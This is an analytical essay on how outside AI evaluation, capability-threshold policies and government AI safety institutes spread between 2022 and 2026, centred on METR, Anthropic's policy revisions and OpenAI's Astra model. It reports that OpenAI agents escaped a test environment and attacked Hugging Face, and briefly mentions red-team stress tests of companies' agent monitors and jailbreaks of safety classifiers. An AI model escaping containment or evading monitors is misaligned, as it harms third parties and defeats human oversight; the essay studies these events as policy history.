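In a 2026 online discussion of Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, people close to METR disagreed about how much had changed. One critic argued that most of the field's resources had gone into a single plan, and that it had failed. Under that plan, evaluators such as METR and Apollo would establish when a model had become dangerous, and companies and governments would commit in advance to what they would do then. These "if-then commitments" required a certain safeguard to be in place if a model reached a certain capability, with delay if necessary. Another participant replied that METR and Apollo had both substantially moved away from the plan at least a year earlier.

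Barnes thought METR's broad theory of how its work would make the world safer had stayed fairly constant. METR would keep asking how dangerous current and upcoming systems were, as an expert body with few conflicts of interest that tried to explain rather than persuade. She added that her memory was not great and that she might once have emphasized conditional commitments more.

Karnofsky also disputed the critic's account of the history. He wrote that the emphasis on evaluations came before the idea of if-then commitments and had attracted more resources at nearly every point. He had joined Anthropic by then and had led the work on its new policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. He was defending a project he had worked on himself, since he recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he collaborated with METR on the early proposals.

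The dates support him on the order of events. Barnes's interviewer in *Crash Testing GPT-4* traced her testing work back to at least the summer of 2022, a year before the threshold-policy proposal. But the group's 2023 homepage already contained a rough if-then commitment, under which a model that passed the replication threshold might have to meet requirements for security, monitoring and alignment. The group said it was exploring this "preliminarily", but it was thinking about tests and their consequences together well before it had a name for the result. The critic, who had assessed grants to both METR and Apollo, also remembered the commitments as central to the case for working there or funding them. That is one person's memory, but it concerns why others joined, which METR's own statements of purpose don't settle.

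Barnes is therefore right about METR's aim but less right about its means. METR dropped certification, made threshold policies a main activity only for a time, and began investigating incidents late. The aim of avoiding surprise is so general that it would have fitted all of these activities, and many others METR never took up.

Staffing was another point of dispute. Barnes estimated that only two or three of METR's employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. A participant went through the staff list, recognized about half the names from years of involvement in the field, and named 14 of them. Both could be right, because Barnes was counting only full-time technical posts. The broader count matters more for how the practice spread, because people can bring shared beliefs with them without having held a safety job.

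### The graph

METR's most famous product is a chart it published in March 2025. It plots the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length was then about an hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months. The charity 80,000 Hours called its interview with Barnes *The most important graph in AI right now*.

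Nothing on the 2023 homepage points to a chart like this. The tests at that time checked whether a particular model could replicate, to inform a decision about that model. But Barnes told Filan in 2024 that she wanted to work backward from a catastrophe to the activities it would involve, then to long and expensive tests of those activities, and finally to cheap tasks that could be used to forecast what the next models would do. She and her colleagues intended to measure and extrapolate, but they do not appear to have planned for one curve to become a general gauge of AI progress or for investors to rely on it.

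Investors did rely on METR's chart. In January 2026 two partners at Sequoia cited it when they named the performance of AI agents on long tasks as the exponential curve to bet on. *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), whose writer had contributed a task to METR's suite, argues that the chart has probably drawn more venture money into AI and that, like Moore's law in the chip industry, it may help cause the trend it describes. One reader objected that the chart appeared only in March 2025, too late to have affected many of the models on it. The claim about venture money is a guess, and investors had many other reasons to be enthusiastic. The essay also grants that governments seem to learn from such evidence, and it praises most of METR's other work.

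Others doubt the measurement itself. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued that the benchmark has become a bellwether of AI progress although its design is not good enough for that role. Whether or not the benchmark is flawed, it is the clearest case at METR of an emergent result, because a deliberate measurement program ended up informing people its founders had not been trying to reach.

### Who wanted evaluators?

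For years the companies decided how much outside testing took place. In 2024 Barnes wrote that their willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity. She conceded that METR could not promise thorough evaluations to every leading developer at short notice, but said companies could offer less demanding kinds of access, such as letting a METR employee work inside the company and observe its processes. She also wanted METR to avoid discouraging competitors.

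Access then widened, partly through steps the companies took for their own reasons. In 2025, OpenAI took recommendations from METR on its safety experiments with gpt-oss, a model anyone could download, and METR published the company's follow-up. Anthropic began writing reports on the risks of its models and asked METR to review some of them. Anthropic's 2026 policy moved toward regular external review, though Karnofsky called this part "quite experimental". In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

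The attack on Hugging Face that summer gave evaluators another job. METR investigated the behavior of OpenAI's agents, and its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate in September. METR raised its $71 million over six months, most of them before the attack, so the attack can't account for much of that money.

Legislators have created a different sort of demand. Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 concerns a state registry of AI auditors. A company that must obtain an audit can no longer decline to be tested, so this is the coercive channel in DiMaggio and Powell's account. Mandatory audits may not favor the organizations that started the practice. Audited firms usually pay their auditors, and METR takes no money from AI companies. If AI developers pay for their audits, the work would better suit a business like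 Irregular, along with accounting and consulting firms that have had no part in this history. A registry could also settle who counts as an evaluator, which nobody has had the authority to do until now.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This was close to what Barnes had suggested two years earlier. The first months afterward were mixed. OpenAI fired Korbak, its main technical contact with METR. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for spotting misaligned behavior by its internal agents. They too found new vulnerabilities. METR also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. This access is useful, but it resembles what METR had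 done at Anthropic in March, and a three-week visit is much less than a standing presence.

### Intention and result

Barnes and her colleagues proposed in writing that outsiders test models for dangerous abilities, both before a company scales up a model and before it releases one. They did this before other organizations took up the practice, which was a deliberate strategy at ARC Evals and METR. No comparable document from that time lays out today's group of evaluators, which includes a London nonprofit that studies deception, an Israeli security business and an institute that campaigns for audits. Across the field, the pattern is closest to a consensus strategy, with Open Philanthropy running something like an umbrella strategy in the early years.

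Shared staff and beliefs spread independent evaluation at first, but commercial opportunity, public incidents and legislation mattered more later. Without ARC Evals, companies would probably still have hired outsiders to attack their models before release, because security firms already sold that service. It is less likely that anyone would have tested for autonomous replication in 2022, or that an evaluator with METR's reputation would have refused the companies' money.

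Outside evaluation has spread and persisted, and it has led companies to open internal systems to people who publish the flaws they find. But one of ARC Evals' early aims remains far off. The group wrote on its 2023 homepage that when a model brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to develop or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it". Companies still choose which evaluators to admit, how long they stay, and whether to release a model after reading their findings.

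## How did capability-threshold policies spread from one proposal to a dozen companies?

An outside evaluator's findings change little if the company hasn't decided how to respond to them. A capability-threshold policy is a developer's attempt to decide in advance. Of the four practices, this one has the clearest blueprint. When only one company had such a policy, a few people published an account of what these policies should contain, why companies would want them and what should happen next.

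### The blueprint

The founding document is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which the group published on 26 September 2023, when its name was still ARC Evals. The group wanted each AI developer to state which dangerous abilities it could safely handle with its existing protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or building stronger ones. It thought a good policy needed five components:

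- limits, the specific observations that would show that further scaling was, or might well be, unsafe
- protections, the existing safeguards that the company needs to contain catastrophic risks
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early signs that a model is nearing a limit
- response, a readiness to pause further improvements if a model passes a limit and the safeguards can't quickly catch up
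- accountability, which covers outside criticism, ways of checking that the company keeps its word, and rules against changing the policy hastily or in secret

METR used biological weapons as an example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making one, its developer would have to stop all users, including its own staff, from getting that help. It would also need security good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that failed to block the help would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. One without good enough security would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing models with that ability until its security improved. For some abilities, such as a capacity to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

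METR foresaw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A company could keep scaling if it judged the risk from other developers unacceptably high and had tried every other way to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

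METR also called it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and that outsiders would compare and criticize the policies while the companies learned from using them. Eventually, it hoped, several companies would have well-tested policies, and lawmakers could draw on their practices and hire the people who had run them. It expected outsiders to want higher standards than the companies had set for themselves.

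The first part of the forecast is less impressive given the dates. Anthropic's policy had taken effect a week earlier, on 19 September, and METR had been consulting several parties, so it probably knew what some companies were drafting. Although Anthropic published first, it had not invented the idea. Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, dated the first formulation to early 2023.

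A small group therefore already intended companies to adopt capability-threshold policies before any company had done so. METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and Painter with help on framing and language.

### Was a pause the point?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from February 2026, Karnofsky recalled three original aims for the policies. The first was to act as "forcing functions", because a company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of lacking it. The second was to serve as a testbed for regulation, because governments find it easier to require what companies already do. The third was to build a shared understanding of the risks and possible remedies. He listed a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal".

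Karnofsky wrote this while defending a revision he had led, which is a reason for caution. METR's post partly supports his account. Every step in its forecast leads toward regulation, none is a pause, and the escape clause would make little sense if the designers had wanted careful companies to stop on their own. In an earlier essay on if-then commitments, Karnofsky also suggested that a company might drop its commitments if someone who ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models.

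But METR also used the prospect of a pause to win support. It told readers who favored a moratorium that, if the evaluations were accurate, they should "expect to halt AI development" wherever dangerous capabilities appeared. Readiness to pause was one of the five components of its proposal. Readers could reasonably take this to mean that companies would stop.

The threat of a pause can make the rest of a policy work even if nobody hopes for a pause. According to Painter, executives tend to see the teams that build new models as the lifeblood of the business and safety work as a pleasant extra. Once they realize that missing safeguards could delay the next model, they start hiring for safety. Karnofsky thought the fear of embarrassment was enough to motivate companies, but others plainly relied on the threat of a pause. By METR's own account, views on pauses varied even within ARC Evals.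 The designers agreed on the form of the policies but not on what a company should do in the hardest case.

### Anthropic goes first

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at the second level. A model would reach the third if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic had developed those tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. The policy defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later, and compared the process to building an airplane while flying it.

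Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay releases, or both, whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them. It was stricter than METR's blueprint about competitors, refusing to treat a model as safe just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since doing so could start a race to the bottom. According to GovAI, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

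The idea reached Anthropic through what DiMaggio and Powell would call the normative channel, since Christiano had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. But Anthropic did much of the design itself. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, delivered to governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November, Amodei (2023) said he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months, written several drafts from scratch and devised the safety levels. He said a co-founder had spent half their time on it. This resembles an umbrella strategy, in which METR set the outline and Anthropic filled it in.

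Anthropic also wanted other companies to follow, and this time there is good evidence from the period. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt them. It called its promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy. Amodei told the summit that he hoped for a "race to the top" among companies and countries, and that the policies were a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute for it.

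Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saw from the start that a company that both releases models and tests them faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy", as he told VentureBeat. To address this, Anthropic required its board to approve any change to the policy.

### Eleven more companies

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework, which it described as exploratory and aimed to have working by early 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) claims that the company encouraged both "within a few months". This seems plausible for OpenAI, whose staff also knew the ARC Evals testers from their work on GPT-4, so copying and shared staff could both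 have played a part. Google DeepMind, however, took eight months and published days before a government summit in Seoul where companies were about to promise such policies.

The policies differ in when they call for a halt. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It requires safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's first policy, by contrast, could require a halt to further training once a model reached the third of its levels.

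At the Seoul summit in May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Painter put the eventual number at up to 20. The companies promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish policies that set capability thresholds and matched them to security and safety measures. As that deadline arrived, Painter said that some companies were still publishing and others would do so the next morning. This was a mild form of the coercive channel. Governments had no law to enforce the promise, but a company that had made it beside ministers would look bad if it arrived in Paris without a policy.

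The signatories still had to decide what to write, and they copied one another. Painter said that METR directly advised many companies on their policies, and that their security staff knew a great deal about security but mostly wanted to know "what is common in the commitments that other companies are making". METR could tell them, and its index of the policies, *Published company policies*, also includes example drafts, one of them for developers behind the frontier, and an offer of help to companies that want it. METR says that the drafts are illustrations and not recommendations, but a company with a deadline and no policy may treat them as recommendations anyway. METR played the role that consultants play in DiMaggio and Powell's account, except that it had a view about where the whole industry should go.

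By early 2026, GovAI counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. If about 20 companies signed in Seoul, several of them evidently had no framework that GovAI considered comparable.

The policies' contents changed as they spread. The early ones covered autonomous replication, ARC Evals' original worry. By 2025 Painter had become more concerned about models that could automate AI research, because nobody could then say with confidence what the next models would be unable to do. He found that companies easily understood this threat.

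Compliance is harder for small companies. One told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean taking all 30 of its researchers off their work. Such a company can publish a policy much more easily than it can follow one, which makes decoupling likely. Painter also worried that developers would publish long evaluations that nobody outside read closely. METR had assumed in its forecast that outsiders would compare policies and so improve them. METR and GovAI do compare them, but in 2025 Painter was still calling for much more outside scrutiny of whether the tests could support companies' claims.

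### What lawmakers borrowed

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties under the EU's AI Act, all call on the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three, and Anthropic's assessment is similar. Governments were now requiring something close to what Anthropic already did, but for a company that had never taken METR's advice or gone to Seoul, the practice was an imposed strategy.

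This part of the 2023 forecast came out best, and Karnofsky and Amodei had both intended it. But METR had expected outsiders to demand more than companies had asked of themselves. According to Karnofsky, governments have instead required companies to have a policy, and have come nowhere near requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated circumstances. He thinks officials care above all about whether a measure is feasible without slowing the industry, and that the best proof of feasibility is that companies already do it. If he is right, the strictest promises in company policies were the least likely to become law, because no company had yet had to keep them.

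Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and the company can rewrite it without changing the compliance document.

### What changed inside Anthropic

The best evidence that a threshold policy changed a company's behavior comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 it activated its third level of protection because it could no longer make a good case that its latest model posed a low risk of helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Its researchers had developed classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and Karnofsky believes they prioritized this work largely because of the policy. Making the classifiers succeed also meant changing production systems, handling customers' complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and persuading busy people in several departments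 to cooperate. He doubts the company would have managed all this without the policy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is among the policy's most persistent critics, questioned the value of the protection, estimating that anyone could get past the safeguards of almost any model with about ten hours of effort. Other participants pointed out that his example concerned a chemical weapon, which the protections did not cover at the time. The testers behind that example said they later got past the biological filters too, with perhaps 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic fixed the flaw after they reported it. The classifiers had therefore made misuse only somewhat harder. Karnofsky himself was unsure whether the result had justified the effort.

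The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff and to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal. But employees disagreed about whether the policy's third level required protection against skilled insiders. Karnofsky suspects that the focus on weights drew attention away from less glamorous security work.

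### Version 3.0

Anthropic loosened its terms in stages. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but it widened the exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. This was close to METR's original escape clause. On 24 February 2026, the third version dropped the promise to pause.

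Competition was one reason the policies spread. How dangerous AI becomes depends on every leading developer, and Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead while Anthropic lost its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky thought some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause there as an opportunity.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a motive to misjudge its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have to protect the weights against the best-equipped governments. RAND, an American research organization, had concluded that security of the highest grade was "currently not possible", so an honest declaration could have meant a pause lasting years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable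 calls, but McCandlish had described this temptation in 2023, and requiring board approval for policy changes did not remove it.

The third difficulty was the tests. A threshold policy works best if a model is clearly above or below the threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low. It then supported a long laboratory trial, which gave no clear evidence that the risk was high, and stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Karnofsky called this range a "grey zone". It also undermines the escape clause, because a company in the grey zone lacks convincing evidence for raising an alarm. Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic had paused and warned the government, it would have seemed to be raising a false alarm.

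The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the more demanding safeguards to the second list. Anthropic will keep its third-level protections whatever its competitors do, and will try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on its models, including internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Outsiders must review a report only in narrow cases. The policy is evidently easier to revise now, as Karnofsky had wanted. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, against four in the previous two and a half years.

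GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first disliked the update but later came to favor it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and eventually invoke the exception, or drop it openly and offer something in return. They preferred the third because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worried that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse, and that Anthropic would be assessing its own work. They also argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

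This defense is weaker because people had relied on the promise. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke commitments that had affected whether people supported the company or worked for it. Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses. He also reproduces an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently had not read the policy.

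After the revision, Hubinger said that he had only described where the policy drew its lines and had never claimed that they could not move. He added that the case for such policies had always depended on regulation following, which now looked extremely unlikely. Habryka thought that a policy was not a commitment if the company could change it whenever it became a constraint. He agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thought a company could be right to break a promise and still owe something for having made it. Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, conceded that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026.

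Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. According to Karnofsky, the revision took about a year, and the company explained it at length, which met METR's condition that changes should not be rushed or opaque. Anthropic kept the policy's accountability component but gave up much of the response component. However, it had advertised the promise to pause as the policy's most notable feature and let its staff use it to answer critics, and the right to revise the policy doesn't cancel that.

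Anthropic's promise to pause is an unusual kind of unrealized strategy. Anthropic says the conditions that would have required a pause never arose, so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. thezvi has committed to admitting error if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost. The six-week training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 is at least a start toward such a pause.

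### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI soon had to apply its own policy. In early August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, would reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet a new security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections against harmful use. It gave only a limited group access to the model's full cyber abilities.

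OpenAI appears to have followed the blueprint, in which a company finds a dangerous ability, slows down, adds safeguards and proceeds. But after the July attack on Hugging Face, it would have had reason to tighten its controls even without a policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the attack and Astra's test results as separate developments.

Some of the evidence favors the policy as the explanation for OpenAI's actions. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that Astra had no part in the attack, so the attack alone gave OpenAI little reason to single out Astra. OpenAI had defined the threshold in advance, and it acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. It had also done much the same without a scandal in June 2025, when it expanded testing and added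 security controls as its models approached the High threshold for biology. OpenAI cited that precedent in August 2026.

The attack had more influence on the safeguards themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the whole framework and adding monitoring with about 20 percent computing overhead. When OpenAI replayed the attack to test its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI dates its stronger requirements for training and testing from the July incident.

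The attack also exposed a gap in the policy. OpenAI's summary of its framework mentions safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. The models that attacked Hugging Face were below that level, since Astra was the first model OpenAI placed there. The company's worst accident happened in its own test environment, with models for which the framework required relatively little before release.

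The policy probably determined which model OpenAI restricted and gave it a public reason for doing so, while the attack determined how much it spent and how far it slowed down. Without the attack, OpenAI would probably have strengthened Astra's cyber protections before release, as it had done for biology, but it probably would not have interrupted development. Without the policy, it would have improved containment everywhere but might have had no agreed point at which to treat Astra differently. Either way, the company's leaders decided when the safeguards were sufficient, and they did so two days after confirming that Astra was at the Critical level.

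GovAI had feared that other companies would follow Anthropic in loosening their commitments. OpenAI became stricter that autumn, though the attack explains this better than either company's policy text does. Habryka had written in February that "if-then commitments are dead", but in late 2026 OpenAI proposed a version of them for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards that require a company to prove its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed a fixed limit. They did not say who would enforce this.

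They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A shared limit would address Anthropic's objection to stopping alone, but companies would still argue about whether a model had crossed it.

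### The 2023 aims in 2026

The spread of these policies was mostly deliberate on METR's part. It intended them for other organizations, described them precisely, and helped to write several. But factors beyond its control also played a large part. Anthropic's leaders did much of the design, and governments in Seoul and later in California, New York and Brussels brought in companies that METR could not have persuaded alone. British officials were already calling for such policies in 2023, so companies would probably have published some kind of safety document without METR, but they would have been less likely to build it around capability thresholds.

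The table compares what the designers and Anthropic hoped for with what had happened by late 2026. Two of the aims, forcing companies to build safeguards and creating consensus, come from Karnofsky's and Anthropic's later accounts. The others are in documents from 2023.

| Aim in 2023 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Several developers adopt reasonably strong policies within months | OpenAI adopted one in three months and Google DeepMind in eight. About a dozen companies now have one, and they differ in strictness. |
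| Outsiders compare the policies and so improve them | METR and GovAI compare them. Few outsiders check the tests behind them in depth. |
| The policies force companies to build safeguards | This worked at Anthropic for chemical and biological misuse, and partly for security. Its higher requirements proved out of reach. |
| Company practice feeds into regulation | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code call for published frameworks. None goes as far as the strictest promises companies had made. |
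| Thresholds create consensus about risk | Mostly failed. Anthropic could not show clearly whether its models had crossed them. |
| Development halts where protections fall behind | Anthropic withdrew its promise. OpenAI interrupted some work on Astra, just after the Hugging Face attack. |
| A company that must keep scaling unsafely says so publicly | No company has formally invoked the escape clause. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead. |

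## Why did governments copy the AI safety institute, and what became of it?

A threshold policy relies on tests of the model, and until 2023 only companies, or outside evaluators with their permission, ran those tests. Governments had almost nobody who could run them. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth joined the British government in June 2023, he found one researcher in its technology department with experience of the most advanced models. A year later the department's AI safety institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and the United States and Japan had founded their own institutes.

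### From adoption to testing

In April 2023 British ministers gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the aim was to build "sovereign" national capabilities and get businesses and public services to adopt the technology. The money would go to infrastructure and public procurement, and the first pilot projects would start within six months. Ministers also wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, largely so that people would trust the systems enough to use them. They did not mention testing other companies' models for dangerous abilities.

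That job appeared within two months, largely through the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. On 24 May he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised them by turning the conversation to risk, invited them to a safety summit in November, and got each to promise his government access to new models before release. TIME's sources remember him asking why the three had signed a statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety did not publish that statement until 30 May, so either Sunak knew about it in advance or the sources have confused two events. The promise of access is better documented, because Sunak announced it in a speech on 12 June.

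Six days after the speech, the government made Hogarth the taskforce's chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research ahead of the summit as "a key focus". That spring, Hogarth had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like" AI. He appealed on Twitter for safety researchers and said he had £100 million "to spend on AI safety", a much narrower purpose than ministers had given in April. Someone unconnected with him copied the appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum as *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, so it soon reached the people most likely to answer it.

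### Who wanted the government to test models?

A handful of people around Sunak shaped the change. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, helped design the taskforce in the spring and later led the summit negotiations, according to TIME. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the government's work on both the summit and the institute, according to his Oxford Martin School profile, *Henry de Zoete*. The lone researcher Hogarth had found was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused his doctorate to join the department. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) describes him as a founder of the institute and a leading figure behind the summit.

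Outsiders were proposing similar things. In June the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called for a national laboratory named Sentinel that would research and test AI. In July Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023) that the taskforce should concentrate on evaluating the most advanced models. He said it first needed to be able to put any question to any model, so that officials could check companies' claims themselves. It should then develop tests for misuse, especially where judging the danger takes classified knowledge, and for misalignment, such as a model deceiving its testers. He thought 15 to 20 people, most of them technical, could do this, and warned that without such staff officials would come to depend on the companies' own account of their models.

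The institute ended up doing nearly all of this, so Clark's essay could pass for the blueprint. But it came after the government had secured access to the models and turned the taskforce toward safety research, so it can't have started the change, though it may have sharpened it. The government also ignored some of his advice. Clark gave a regular survey of the state of the field low priority, because he thought officials spent too much time "producing paper", and the government commissioned an international one at its own summit. (He was writing while on paternity leave and said that Anthropic might not share his views. The company's chief executive had, of course, already agreed to let the taskforce test its models.)

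### The summit deadline

By September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and had a single mission, to evaluate risk from the most advanced models. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed staff who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Christiano was on its advisory board. ARC Evals was to help it assess risks before the summit, and Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety was to help it reach other scientists. The safety field thus supplied much of the expertise, but the board also included the head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and a family doctor. The partners included a commercial cybersecurity firm, and the director, Ollie Ilott, who was in practice Hogarth's deputy, came from Sunak's private office.

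With eight weeks left before the summit, Hogarth said that "time is of the essence". In a speech on 26 October, Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI safety institute. Hogarth (2023) reported on 30 October that the taskforce's research team had tripled in size and would present its work on the summit's first day. Sunak launched the institute on 2 November, the second day, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described this as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing". By then the taskforce was about six months old and had had three names.

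By the institute's count, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at the Bletchley Park summit. A smaller group of governments and leading companies agreed to work together on safety testing. The participants also backed a scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who modeled it partly on the reports that governments commission on climate change.

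British officials had planned a well-funded expert unit that answered to the prime minister and could hire quickly, modelled on the taskforce that bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines. The unit's mission came from Sunak's interest in the risks and from the people he and his advisers brought in. The summit gave them a deadline for having something to show and an occasion to make a temporary body permanent. Sunak set the aim and Hogarth's team worked out what a government tester would do, which is a fair example of an umbrella strategy inside one government.

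Officials and the companies worked out the terms of access last, although the companies had already promised "early or priority access". According to TIME, officials asked for the models' weights, which the companies regarded as their most valuable property and refused to hand over. Officials dropped the request when they realized they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface. They also worried that companies might watch the tests and learn how to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

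The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Barnes described METR's purpose in similar terms the next year. The institute would run tests, do research and share information. Early tests would cover AI's ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, including autonomous replication. Ministers wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

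### What the first institutes had in common

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute in London on 1 November, six days after Sunak's speech and a day before Britain launched its own. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the three, using mainly the governments' own announcements, plans and reports. These documents are better evidence of what the institutes were for than of what they did. The paper found that all three were government bodies with technical staff, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Each worked on research, standards and cooperation with others, and evaluations connected these activities.

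Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes' lack of powers had helped by sparing them some of the bureaucracy and political complications that come with regulating. They attributed the institutes' success in hiring well-known researchers partly to their technical focus. Companies still had a reason to cooperate, since governments might otherwise pass laws.

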